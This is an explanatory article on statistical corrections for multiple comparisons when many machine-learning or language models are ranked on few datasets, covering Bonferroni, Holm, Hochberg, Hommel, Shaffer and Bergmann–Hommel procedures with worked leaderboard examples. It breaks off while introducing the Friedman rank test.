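# Corrections for multiple comparisons when many models are evaluated on few datasets

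## Why does comparing many models call for a correction?

A correction for multiple comparisons is a statistical rule that requires stronger evidence for each claim when researchers make many claims from the same data. Comparisons of AI models often need one. Researchers run k models on N datasets, get one score per model on each dataset, and look for pairs of models whose scores differ by more than luck would explain. A "model" here is any system under comparison, from a large language model to a small learning algorithm, and a "dataset" is one test collection. Two models make only one pair, but twenty make 190, and some of those pairs will probably show a large gap even if all twenty models are equally good.

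*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) gives a small example comparing four versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. One version has fixed settings, one has the setting m tuned, one has the setting cf tuned, and one has both tuned. The scores are AUC values, which measure how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

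| Dataset | C4.5 | C4.5, m tuned | C4.5, cf tuned | C4.5, both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.798 |
| breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.590 | 0.569 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.898 |
| iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.931 |
| liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.609 | 0.685 |
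| lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.625 |
| lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | 0.866 | 0.875 |
| mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.962 |
| rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | 0.614 | 0.669 |
| voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.946 | 0.970 |
| *average* | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.827 |

The version with both settings tuned has the highest average on these fourteen datasets, and we can see that without a statistical test. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, compares this with an election in which officials have counted every vote, so the winner is known. Researchers need tests when they want to draw conclusions about datasets that nobody has run yet. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, make the same distinction, with one kind of interval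 for a model's rank on a task already observed and another for its rank on a new task. Generalizing to new datasets assumes that they come from the same population as the old ones. Benchmark builders seldom sample their datasets at random from any population, so researchers are usually just hoping that the collection is typical.

### Testing one pair

The version with both settings tuned scores higher than the plain version on eleven datasets, lower on two, and the same on the mushroom dataset. Would the tuned version lead again?

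A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two models are equally good, so that each is as likely as the other to win on any new dataset. Under that hypothesis, the thirteen untied datasets would behave like thirteen tosses of a fair coin. There are 8,192 equally likely sequences of thirteen tosses, and 184 of them are at least as lopsided as eleven to two in either direction. The ratio, 184/8,192 or about 0.022, is the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal. (This is the sign test, one of the crudest tests available because it ignores the size of each win.) As Demšar points out, the p-value is not the probability that the models are equal, though it is easy to misread it that way.

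Researchers then compare the p-value with a significance level, α, which they fix beforehand, usually at 0.05. If the p-value is at or below α, as it is here, they claim a difference.

Such a procedure can go wrong in two ways. It can produce a false claim of a difference when the models are equal and the data happened to be lopsided. This is a Type I error, and α is the accepted probability of it. It can also miss a real difference, which is a Type II error. The power of the test is the probability of detecting a real difference, or one minus the probability of a Type II error. Power depends on the size of the difference and the amount of data. Suppose the tuned version would win on 80% of all datasets in the long run, which is a large advantage. With thirteen datasets, the sign test needs at least eleven wins to reach the 0.05 level, and a model that wins 80% of the time gets that many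 only about half the time. The power is therefore about 50%, even for a single pair with no correction.

A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of equality. OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means*, a page from a statistics textbook, gives an example where conditions A and B do not differ significantly, nor do B and C, yet A and C do. These results would be contradictory only if "not significant" meant "the same".

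The count of wins compares the two models on the same dataset each time. This matters because scores in the table run from 0.563 to 1.000, and nearly all of that spread comes from the datasets, since lung cancer is hard for every version and mushroom is trivial. The two averages differ by 0.022. If one group had tested the plain version on fourteen datasets and another the tuned version on fourteen different ones, the standard error of that difference (its typical chance variation) would be about 0.059, and the gap could not be told apart from chance. Subtracting the scores dataset by dataset cancels the difficulty that the two models share, and the standard error falls to 0.008. Demšar distrusts averages over such different problems for other reasons, but pairing still makes the standard error about seven times smaller here. Pairing also works on the questions inside a dataset. Miller (2024),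 in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls it a "free" reduction in variance, because even unrelated language models tend to do badly on the same questions.

How large is the sample, then? For a claim about new datasets it is N, here fourteen, however many questions or patients each dataset holds. Write σ² for the variance of the true difference between two models from one dataset to the next, and ω² for the noise that a single question adds to the measured difference. With N datasets of n questions each, the average difference has variance

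σ²/N + ω²/(Nn).

Adding questions to each dataset shrinks the right-hand term but not the left-hand one. In the table, the advantage of tuning ranges from −0.030 on breast cancer to +0.100 on lymphography. With a million patients per dataset, we could measure each of those differences very precisely but would learn nothing about what tuning does on a fifteenth dataset. Demšar notes that N, the number of datasets, can be as small as five and is usually well below 30.

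N can be smaller than the number of scores a leaderboard lists. GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard for time series forecasting models, lists scores on 97 test configurations. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) traced these to 28 datasets, four of which supply eight configurations each. They treat the leaderboard's evidence as 28 independent draws because scores on configurations from the same dataset rise and fall together.

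### Testing every pair

Each of k models can be paired with k−1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are m = k(k−1)/2 pairs. The four versions of C4.5 make 6 pairs, five models make 10, ten make 45, twenty make 190 and a hundred make 4,950. The number of datasets does not grow this way. A tabular-data leaderboard examined by Neuhof and Benjamini has 44 models, which make 946 pairs, but only 51 datasets.

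Suppose now that all the models are equal, so that every claim of a difference is false. One test at level α stays clear of a false claim with probability 1−α. If the m tests were independent, the probability that all of them stay clear would be (1−α) multiplied by itself m times. The probability of at least one false claim somewhere in the set is what remains:

1 − (1−α)^m.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim in a set of tests. When each test uses α = 0.05, this rate grows quickly with the number of tests.

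| Models (k) | Pairs (m) | Family-wise error rate if tests were independent | Expected number of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 26.5% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 40.1% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 90.1% | 2.25 |
| 20 | 190 | 99.99% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | practically 100% | 247.5 |

The last column is m × α, which holds whether or not the tests are independent. The values in the family-wise column are correct only if the tests are independent, but tests between pairs of models are not.

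Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs at the 0.05 level. Across 2,000 runs, 19.2% produced at least one false claim (with a simulation error of about one percentage point), compared with the 26.5% that the formula gives. Bonferroni's correction, which divides α by the number of tests, lowered the rate to 4.2%. He sampled questions rather than datasets, but the uncorrected rate is lower than the formula's because the pairs share models, so the same gap would appear with datasets.

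False claims tend to occur together because many of the comparisons share a model. Suppose the models are A, B, C and D. If A happens to do well on the questions drawn in a run, it looks better than B, C and D. If all four scores are equally noisy and equally correlated with one another, the differences A−B and A−C have a correlation of exactly one half. Four models give six pairs, and in twelve of the fifteen ways to choose two of those pairs, the two share a model. With six tests at the 0.05 level, the average number of false claims per run is still 0.3, as in the table, but they all fall in 19.2% of the runs. Fewer runs contain a false claim than if the tests were independent, but those that do contain about 1.6 on average, rather than about 1.1.

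So the formula overstates the risk, by about seven percentage points with four models and by more with a dozen, though the gap shrinks again when k is very large because both figures approach 100%. OnlineStatBook puts the chance of at least one false claim at about 70% when all 66 pairs of twelve equal means are compared, while the formula, which assumes independence, gives 97%. Even 70% is fourteen times the 5% rate that a reader would expect from "significant at 0.05".

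Statisticians already know this, but researchers who compare models have been slow to act on it. Demšar read the papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning from 1999 to 2003 and found that pairwise t-tests were almost the only method used to judge significance, and that only a few papers a year applied Bonferroni's correction. He describes a typical result in which seven algorithms are compared with 21 tests, followed by a list of which ones beat which. He writes that, because chance alone will produce some of the entries, "listing them makes little sense".

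A subtler version of the mistake is to count only the comparisons that end up in the paper. The paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine models and discusses only the eight neighbouring pairs. It still corrects for all 36 possible pairs, because all 36 were open to inspection before anyone decided which to highlight.

Correction can make a large difference to published rankings. Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open language models with similar accuracy on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after. The drop was steeper on GIFT-Eval. Among the 45 pairs in the leaderboard's top ten, Sikder and Pillutla found 12 or 13 significant differences before correction, depending on the test, and one or none after. Some of the lost differences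 may well be real, because requiring stronger evidence for every pair reduces the power to detect real differences.

### A tournament with 253 pairs

Uncorrected tests still appear in prominent comparisons. In a February draft, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked whether language models can predict business success better than people. Nineteen language models, three investors with MBA training and a pooled crowd of 346 managers predicted how 30 live projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would rank by money raised. The score for each of these 23 evaluators was the rank correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is chance. The projects take the place of datasets here, so N is 30.

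Twenty-three evaluators make 253 pairs. For each pair, the researchers redrew the 30 projects at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and checked how reliably one evaluator stayed ahead of the other. At the 90% level (α = 0.10), they counted 96 significant differences, or 37.9% of the pairs. They mention no correction in their description of the tests.

If all 23 evaluators were equally good, we would expect 253 × 0.10, or about 25, false positives. (At the more usual 0.05 level, it would be about 13.) The tournament found 96 significant differences, and the scores run from 0.74 down to 0.04, so it is hard to believe that the evaluators are all equally good. But subtracting 25 from 96 wouldn't reliably give the number of real differences. A pair that really differs can't produce a false positive, so the expected number is probably below 25. And because every pair uses the same 30 projects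 and shares its evaluators with many other pairs, the actual number in one tournament could be far from the average. We also can't tell which of the 96 differences are false positives.

This affects the paper's main finding. The best language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and the best human scored 0.45, a difference with a p-value of 0.063. If the two evaluators in each of the 253 pairs were equally good, about 16 pairs would be expected to show a p-value that low by chance. The researchers could not know which model and which human would score highest until the results were in. If they had named these two evaluators in advance and tested only them, the other 252 pairs would be irrelevant. The evidence for a gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the pooled crowd is stronger. Its p-value is 0.001, and the expected number of p-values that low among 253 equally matched pairs is only about 0.25.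 Csaszar and colleagues say that 30 projects are enough to detect large differences but too few to separate evaluators of similar rank.

A reader who can accept a few mistakes among 96 claims may care more about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among all the claims made, than about the family-wise error rate. Holding the false discovery rate at 5% allows about one false claim in twenty on average, while holding the family-wise error rate at 5% allows only a 5% chance of making any false claim.

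## How do Bonferroni's correction and its refinements work, and how fast do they tighten?

Under Bonferroni's correction, researchers who compare m pairs of models claim a difference only where the p-value is at or below α/m. Ten models form 45 pairs, so at α = 0.05 the threshold is 0.05/45, or about 0.0011.

To prove that this keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α, we need one fact about probability. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, because adding the chances counts any overlap more than once. Suppose that m₀ of the m pairs consist of two equally good models. Only those pairs can produce a false claim, and each does so with probability at most α/m. The probability of at least one false claim is therefore at most

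m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

The limit on the family-wise error rate holds no matter which pairs of models are equal, or how many, which statisticians call strong control. Weak control covers only the case where all the models are equal, so it is little use on a leaderboard where some models are plainly better than others.

Researchers can get the same result by multiplying each p-value by m and comparing the product, called an adjusted p-value, with α. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, recommend reporting adjusted p-values because readers can compare them with any significance level.

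### Independence is not required

The proof of Bonferroni's correction does not assume that the tests are independent, and Lazzeroni and Ray (2010), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests*, state that the guarantee holds for any relationship among them. This matters here because pairs that share a model are never independent, so a correction that required independence could not be used to compare every model with every other. Many people mistakenly believe that Bonferroni's correction assumes independence. Demšar, summarizing an earlier paper by Steven Salzberg, writes that the correction is weak "since it supposes the independence of the hypotheses". Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, also write that it implicitly assumes independent test statistics.

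Bonferroni's correction doesn't require independent tests. The confusion probably comes from the formula 1 − (1−α)^m for the family-wise error rate, which does. Even for independent tests, Bonferroni's correction is slightly stricter than necessary. With 45 such tests, its threshold of 0.00111 gives a family-wise error rate of 4.88%, while a threshold of about 0.00114 would give 5%.

Positive correlation between the tests makes Bonferroni's correction stricter still. If all 45 tests always agreed, they would amount to a single test, and the family-wise error rate would be only 0.11%. *Multiple significance tests*, a short guide for medical researchers, gives a milder example. A trial tests two treatments for their effect on the share of babies below the 10th centile of birth weight, and again on the share below the 3rd. Every baby in the second group is also in the first, so the tests tend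 to agree. The true error rate is then below 5% by an unknown amount, so the correction's guarantee still holds, but the tests have less power.

When researchers compare all pairs of ten models, most of the loss of power comes from making 45 comparisons, and very little from ignoring how they overlap, as Bonferroni's correction does. The critical value is the number of standard errors that must separate two models before the p-value reaches the threshold. Bonferroni's critical value is 3.261. If all the scores are equally noisy and equally correlated, the exact value is 3.164, which Demšar lists for the Nemenyi test, a test based on ranks. Bonferroni's correction would give 3.164 for about 32 pairs. With the higher value, researchers would need about 5% more data to have the same power.

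### Holm's procedure

Bonferroni's rule uses the same threshold for every pair, as though all m pairs might still be equal. But once researchers have good evidence that one pair differs, at most m−1 equal pairs remain. In 1979 the Swedish statistician Sture Holm turned this into a procedure:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is above that threshold, stop and claim nothing.
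3. Otherwise claim that difference, and compare the next p-value with α/(m−1), the one after it with α/(m−2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Claim neither that difference nor any that comes later in the order.

The looser threshold still keeps the probability of making any false claim at or below α. When the procedure makes its first false claim, all its earlier claims were correct, so all m₀ equal pairs still remained and the threshold was at most α/m₀. A false claim is therefore possible only if at least one of the m₀ equal pairs has a p-value of α/m₀ or less. By the same addition as before, the probability of this is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

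Holm's procedure is also valid under arbitrary dependence between the p-values, as *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) notes. It rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni's rule rejects, and sometimes more. The only advantage Demšar could find in using a single fixed threshold is that it is easier to describe and draw.

The gain can still be small. Ten models give 45 pairwise comparisons, so the second threshold is 0.05/44 instead of 0.05/45, which lowers the critical value from 3.261 to 3.254. The thresholds loosen noticeably only after many rejections. If the smallest p-value is above α/m, Holm's procedure rejects no hypotheses, just like Bonferroni's rule.

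### Hochberg's and Hommel's procedures

Yosef Hochberg's procedure of 1988 uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the other end:

1. Compare the largest p-value with α. If it is at or below α, claim all m differences.
2. Otherwise compare the second largest with α/2, the third largest with α/3, and so on.
3. At the first p-value that is at or below its threshold, claim that difference and every difference with a smaller p-value.

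Holm's procedure stops at the first failure, while Hochberg's continues past failures until it reaches a success. Hochberg's procedure therefore never yields fewer claims than Holm's.

Gerhard Hommel's procedure, from the same year, is harder to follow:

1. Choose a number j and take the j largest p-values.
2. Check whether the smallest of these is above α/j, the next above 2α/j, and so on up to the largest, which must be above α.
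3. Find the largest j for which all j checks succeed.
4. Claim every difference with a p-value of α/j or less. If no j works, claim all m.

Hommel's procedure replaces m in Bonferroni's rule with j, which is roughly the largest number of pairs that could all still be equal, judging by the p-values. Meijer, Krebs and colleagues (2017), in *A shortcut for Hommel's procedure in linearithmic time*, give an example with four tests whose p-values are 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90. Bonferroni's, Holm's and Hochberg's procedures find no differences. In Hommel's, j = 4 fails because the second p-value, 0.02, is not above 2 × 0.05/4 = 0.025, and j = 3 fails because 0.03 is not above 2 × 0.05/3 ≈ 0.033. But j = 2 works, so the threshold is 0.05/2 = 0.025, and the procedure finds two differences.

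Under Hommel's procedure, a change to one model's scores on a leaderboard can alter the verdict on two others. Suppose that three models A, B and C give p-values of 0.018 for A against B, 0.026 for A against C and 0.9 for B against C. The difference between A and B is then significant. If the p-value for A against C were 0.034 instead, j would rise from 2 to 3, the threshold would fall to 0.0167, and the difference between A and B would no longer be significant, although neither model had changed. *A Framework for Monte Carlo based Multiple Testing* (2014) gives a general version of this example.

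Hochberg's and Hommel's procedures also need an assumption that Holm's doesn't, because both depend on an inequality that R. J. Simes published in 1986. Among the p-values of the m₀ pairs that are truly equal, Bonferroni's argument limits to α the chance that the smallest is at or below α/m₀. Simes's inequality puts the same limit on the chance that, for at least one k from 1 to m₀, the kth smallest is at or below kα/m₀. This is a stronger statement, and it doesn't hold for every kind of dependence. According to *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020), a test based on the inequality has exactly the right error rate when the p-values are independent, is conservative under positive dependence, and produces slightly too many false claims under negative dependence.

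The usual sufficient condition is positive regression dependence. Roughly, it means that a small p-value in one test of a true null hypothesis makes small p-values in the other tests more likely, or at least no less likely. Comparisons with a single control are the natural case, because every rival looks better if the control happens to do badly. *Valid test for multi-arm trials with generalized linear models under covariate-adaptive randomization* (2026) recommends Simes-type procedures for clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control, because they have higher power and are valid under positive dependence.

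*False discovery control for pairwise comparisons* (Liu, Leung and Shao, 2017) points out that when all pairs are compared, the test statistics do not satisfy positive regression dependence. For example, if model B gets lucky, it looks better against C, but A looks worse against B. The usual guarantee for Hochberg's and Hommel's procedures therefore doesn't cover all-pairs comparisons, though the procedures may still be valid there. The paper does prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which also relies on Simes's inequality, controls the false discovery rate for all pairs in the limit where both the number of groups and the number of observations in each group grow large. That is encouraging for large leaderboards with plenty of data, but it doesn't settle whether the procedure works for ten models on a dozen datasets, and it doesn't apply to the family-wise error rate.

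Hommel also devised a stricter version that is valid under any dependence. It multiplies Bonferroni's divisor by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to 1/j, which is about 4.4 for 45 pairs. If only one pair had a small p-value, it would need to be about 0.00025 or lower to be significant, compared with 0.0011 under Bonferroni's rule.

Demšar cites earlier work that found little practical difference in power between Holm's procedure and the more elaborate ones. *On Asymptotic Behaviors of Stepwise Multiple Testing Procedures* (2022) gives some theoretical support for this. It considers the case where all the null hypotheses are true and the number of tests grows without limit. The family-wise error rates of Hommel's procedure and Bonferroni's rule then both tend to 1 − e^(−α), or 4.88% at α = 0.05, if the tests are independent, and to zero if every pair of tests has the same positive correlation.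 Comparisons between models don't all have the same correlation, so the second result applies only loosely. Holm's procedure is the safer default for comparing all pairs of models, because both the extra power of the more elaborate procedures and their guarantee of error control are uncertain.

### Equality among models is transitive

Holm's procedure allows for more equal pairs than can exist. If models A and B differ, a third model C cannot equal both, so at least one other pair must differ too. This holds without any assumption about the data.

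Juliet Shaffer's 1986 procedure follows Holm's steps but divides α by the largest number of equal pairs logically possible at each step. With ten models, Holm's procedure still allows for 44 equal pairs after the first claim. But if at least one pair differs, at most 36 pairs can be equal, which happens when one model stands apart and the other nine are all equal. Shaffer's second threshold is therefore 0.05/36, which Holm's procedure reaches only at the tenth step. The first threshold is still α/m. The proof for Holm's procedure also works for Shaffer's, so neither needs an assumption about dependence.

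Shaffer's first version depends only on how many differences researchers have already claimed, while the second also depends on which ones. Bergmann and Hommel's 1988 procedure goes through every possible way of sorting the models into groups of equals. For each grouping, it applies Bonferroni's rule to the pairs of models that the grouping treats as equal. If the smallest p-value among those pairs is above α divided by the number of those pairs, the data are compatible with the grouping. Researchers then claim a difference between two models only if no compatible grouping puts them together.

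(Statisticians call the general idea closed testing: claim a difference only after rejecting every combination of null hypotheses that includes it. Bonferroni's rule applied to all combinations gives Holm's procedure, and Simes's inequality gives Hommel's. Bergmann and Hommel save power by leaving out the combinations that are logically impossible.)

García and Herrera tried these procedures on 30 datasets and five classifiers: C4.5, a nearest-neighbour method (1-NN), naive Bayes, a kernel method and the rule learner CN2. They measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, ranked the classifiers on each dataset, and calculated p-values from the differences in average rank.

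| Pair | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Shaffer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 and kernel | 0.00000004 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| naive Bayes and kernel | 0.0000002 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0083 |
| kernel and CN2 | 0.0029 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 |
| C4.5 and 1-NN | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 |
| 1-NN and kernel | 0.0080 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 1-NN and naive Bayes | 0.0101 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |
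| C4.5 and CN2 | 0.0128 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| naive Bayes and CN2 | 0.0247 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| 1-NN and CN2 | 0.744 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| C4.5 and naive Bayes | 0.807 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni's rule yields four significant differences, Holm's procedure five, Shaffer's first version six, and Bergmann and Hommel's procedure eight. Those eight are the same pairs that would be significant without any correction. On the same p-values, Hochberg's procedure would yield five and Hommel's seven.

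The seventh pair, C4.5 and CN2, shows how the extra claims arise. Its p-value is 0.0128. Shaffer's first version sets the threshold at 0.05/4, or 0.0125, because four of the ten pairs could still be equal after six claims. But the four pairs left here cannot all be equal. If C4.5 equalled CN2, and CN2 equalled 1-NN, then C4.5 would equal 1-NN, and the researchers have already claimed that those two differ. At most three equalities are possible, so the threshold can rise to 0.05/3, or 0.0167, and the pair passes. The same reasoning then leaves at most two equalities, which raises the threshold to 0.025, and naive Bayes and CN2 pass with a p-value of 0.0247.

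Several of these margins are tiny. García and Herrera remark that the example is well suited to showing differences in power, and with slightly different data the procedures might have agreed. They therefore ran a second experiment, following Demšar's design, in which they repeatedly drew ten datasets from a collection of 50 and counted how often each procedure detected a difference between the classifiers. To vary the size of the true difference, they chose each dataset with a probability proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−bd)), where d is C4.5's accuracy minus 1-NN's on that dataset. When b is zero, every dataset is equally likely to be drawn, and as b rises, datasets on which C4.5 is more accurate become increasingly likely.

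Bergmann and Hommel's procedure separated C4.5 from 1-NN most often, followed by Shaffer's, and its advantage was already visible at b = 0. Bonferroni's rule, which García and Herrera call the Nemenyi procedure, was clearly the most conservative. García and Herrera published these results as graphs, without a table of counts. More claims need not mean more correct claims, since nobody knows which of these classifiers are truly equal. But the extra claims are probably mostly real, because all four procedures have the same limit on false claims if the individual p-values are sound.

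García and Herrera advise against Bonferroni's rule, accept Holm's procedure when there are many datasets relative to the number of classifiers, and strongly encourage Shaffer's, which is barely harder to use. They reserve Bergmann and Hommel's, the most powerful of these procedures, for cases where the differences are small, because it takes so much computation. The number of groupings it has to check grows from 51 for five models to 21,146 for nine and about 52 trillion for twenty, so it becomes impractical on the leaderboards with the most pairs to compare.

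### Nine language models and three equal p-values

Holm's procedure can give several comparisons the same adjusted p-value even when the differences being tested are not the same size, which can look like a bug. The *evalci* paper ranks nine language models by their accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and uses Holm's procedure to correct for the 36 pairwise comparisons. Five of the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking differ significantly. The other three pairs have accuracy gaps of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 percentage points, but all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

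To get adjusted p-values under Holm's procedure, researchers multiply the smallest p-value by m, the next by m−1, and so on, down to 1 for the largest. If a product is smaller than an earlier one, they replace it with the largest earlier product. They do this because the procedure stops at the first failure, so a later comparison can't be significant when an earlier one isn't.

These three pairs have the largest p-values of the 36, so their multipliers are 3, 2 and 1. The table below gives their p-values, recalculated from the published accuracies with a normal approximation.

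| Pair | Gap in accuracy (points) | p-value | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.017 | 3 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.025 | 2 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.029 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.052 |

The first product is the largest, so it replaces the other two. The paper attributes the tie to a large adjusted value carrying forward to smaller raw p-values, but it carries forward to larger ones. The recalculated value is also 0.052 instead of 0.065. *evalci* estimates p-values by randomly shuffling scores, which may account for part of the gap. Both values are just above 0.05.

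Shaffer's and Bergmann and Hommel's procedures would not help, because the three pairs involve six different models and all three differences could therefore be zero at once. Hochberg's procedure would reverse the result. The largest of the 36 p-values is about 0.029, which is below 0.05, so the procedure would declare all 36 differences significant at the first step. Its missing guarantee for all pairs is less of a worry here, because the other 33 differences are hardly in doubt and Simes's inequality holds for the three close pairs. Those pairs share no model, and the paper treats each model's answers as a separate random sample, so their p-values are independent.

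Whether two models are compared question by question matters more than which correction procedure is used. *evalci* had only the overall accuracies, so it could not make this paired comparison. It notes that a paired test would have more power, so with one, probably no more than three neighbouring pairs would remain unresolved.

### The cost of adding models

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so Bonferroni's threshold shrinks quickly, but the critical value grows much more slowly. The next table assumes α = 0.05 and enough data for the average difference between two models to follow a normal distribution. The baseline for the last two columns is a study with just enough data for 80% power on a single pair.

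| Models (k) | Pairs (m) | Threshold (α/m) | Critical value | Power for one pair with the same data | Data for 80% power, relative to one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.960 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 2.807 | 50% | 1.70 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.00111 | 3.261 | 32% | 2.14 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.000263 | 3.649 | 20% | 2.57 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.0000408 | 4.103 | 10% | 3.11 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.0000101 | 4.415 | 5% | 3.52 |

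From two models to a hundred, the threshold becomes 4,950 times smaller, while the critical value only slightly more than doubles. The reason is that the tails of the normal curve thin out extremely fast. For a large value c, the probability that a standard normal variable lies more than c from zero, in either direction, is approximately

√(2/π) × e^(−c²/2) / c.

Setting this equal to α/m and taking logarithms gives

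c² ≈ 2 ln m + 2 ln(1/α) + ln(2/π) − 2 ln c.

At α = 0.05 the two middle terms add up to 5.54. For 45 pairs, the formula gives a critical value of about 3.28, close to the exact 3.261. As m grows, 2 ln m outgrows the other terms, so c grows roughly as √(2 ln m). This approximates the growth of c better than its value, since the other terms still matter at m = 45, where √(2 ln m) is only 2.76. Because k models give about k²/2 pairs, the critical value grows roughly as 2√(ln k).

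The sample size follows from the critical value. To have 80% power, the true difference between two models must be c + 0.84 standard errors, because a normal variable lands no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the true difference is δ and the standard deviation of the observed differences is σ, the required sample size is therefore

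n = (c + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

For one pair the squared term is 7.85, and for 45 pairs it is 16.83, or 2.14 times as much. If 100 datasets are enough to compare two models, then 214 are enough to give every pair among ten models the same power for a difference of the same size, and 352 are enough for a hundred models. (The 80% applies to each pair separately. Detecting every real difference at once would take more data.)

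Lazzeroni and Ray found the same pattern in genetics, where a study may test a million variants. Ten tests need about 70% more data than one, but ten million need only 13% more than one million. Their rule of thumb for 80% power is to multiply the sample size for one test by 1 + 0.68 × log₁₀(m), where m is the number of tests. If every pair of models is compared, the factor is 2.12 for ten models (45 tests) and 3.51 for a hundred (4,950 tests).

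The amount of data needed therefore rises fastest over the first few models. Going from two models to ten requires slightly more than twice the data, while going from ten to a hundred requires another 64%. The problem is more serious for researchers who can't collect more data, because they lose power. A difference between two models that has an 80% chance of being detected when only that pair is tested has a 32% chance when ten models are compared. When data are plentiful, comparing many models is only a moderate burden. With few datasets, the normal curve is unreliable for such small probabilities, and the burden can be far greater.

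## How does the usual rank test for tables of models and datasets work?

Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures need a p-value for each pair of models, but they don't specify how to get those p-values from a table of scores. In 2006 Demšar recommended a way to do this that became standard in machine learning. Researchers rank the models on each dataset, use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and then use a Nemenyi test to find out which pairs differ. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, call this the long-standing "gold standard". It has also spread to newer kinds of systems. For example, *MemCo* (2026) applies the Friedman test to agents built on large language models.

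### Ranking the models

On each dataset, the model with the best score gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and the worst gets rank k. Models with equal scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. The four versions of C4.5 get these ranks:

| Dataset | C4.5 | C4.5, m tuned | C4.5, cf tuned | C4.5, both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (sample) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| breast cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
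| breast cancer wisconsin | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cmc | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ionosphere | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| iris | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| liver disorders | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| lung cancer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| lymphography | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| mushroom | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| primary tumor | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| rheum | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| voting | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| wine | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| *average rank* | 3.143 | 2.000 | 2.893 | 1.964 |

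A model's average rank is one plus the average number of other models that beat it per dataset, counting a tie as half. Plain C4.5 has an average rank of 3.143, so about two of the three other models beat it on a typical dataset.

With ranks, researchers don't have to decide whether a gap of 0.02 on one dataset means as much as a gap of 0.02 on another, and a single exceptional result can't outweigh all the others. The main alternative, repeated-measures ANOVA, uses the scores themselves and assumes that they are normally distributed and that the difference between two models has the same variance across datasets for every pair of models. Demšar doubts that machine-learning results meet these assumptions. Switching to ranks may not lose much power either. When Milton Friedman compared his rank test with ANOVA on 56 problems in 1940, the two tests gave different results at the 0.05 level on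 only six. Only ANOVA found a difference in two of those, and only the rank test did in the other four.

### The Friedman test

The null hypothesis is that all k models are equally good, so that every possible ordering of them is equally likely on each dataset. Each average rank should then be close to (k+1)/2, which is 2.5 for four models. The Friedman statistic measures how far the average ranks stray from that value:

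χ²_F = 12N / (k(k+1)) × Σ (R_j − (k+1)/2)²

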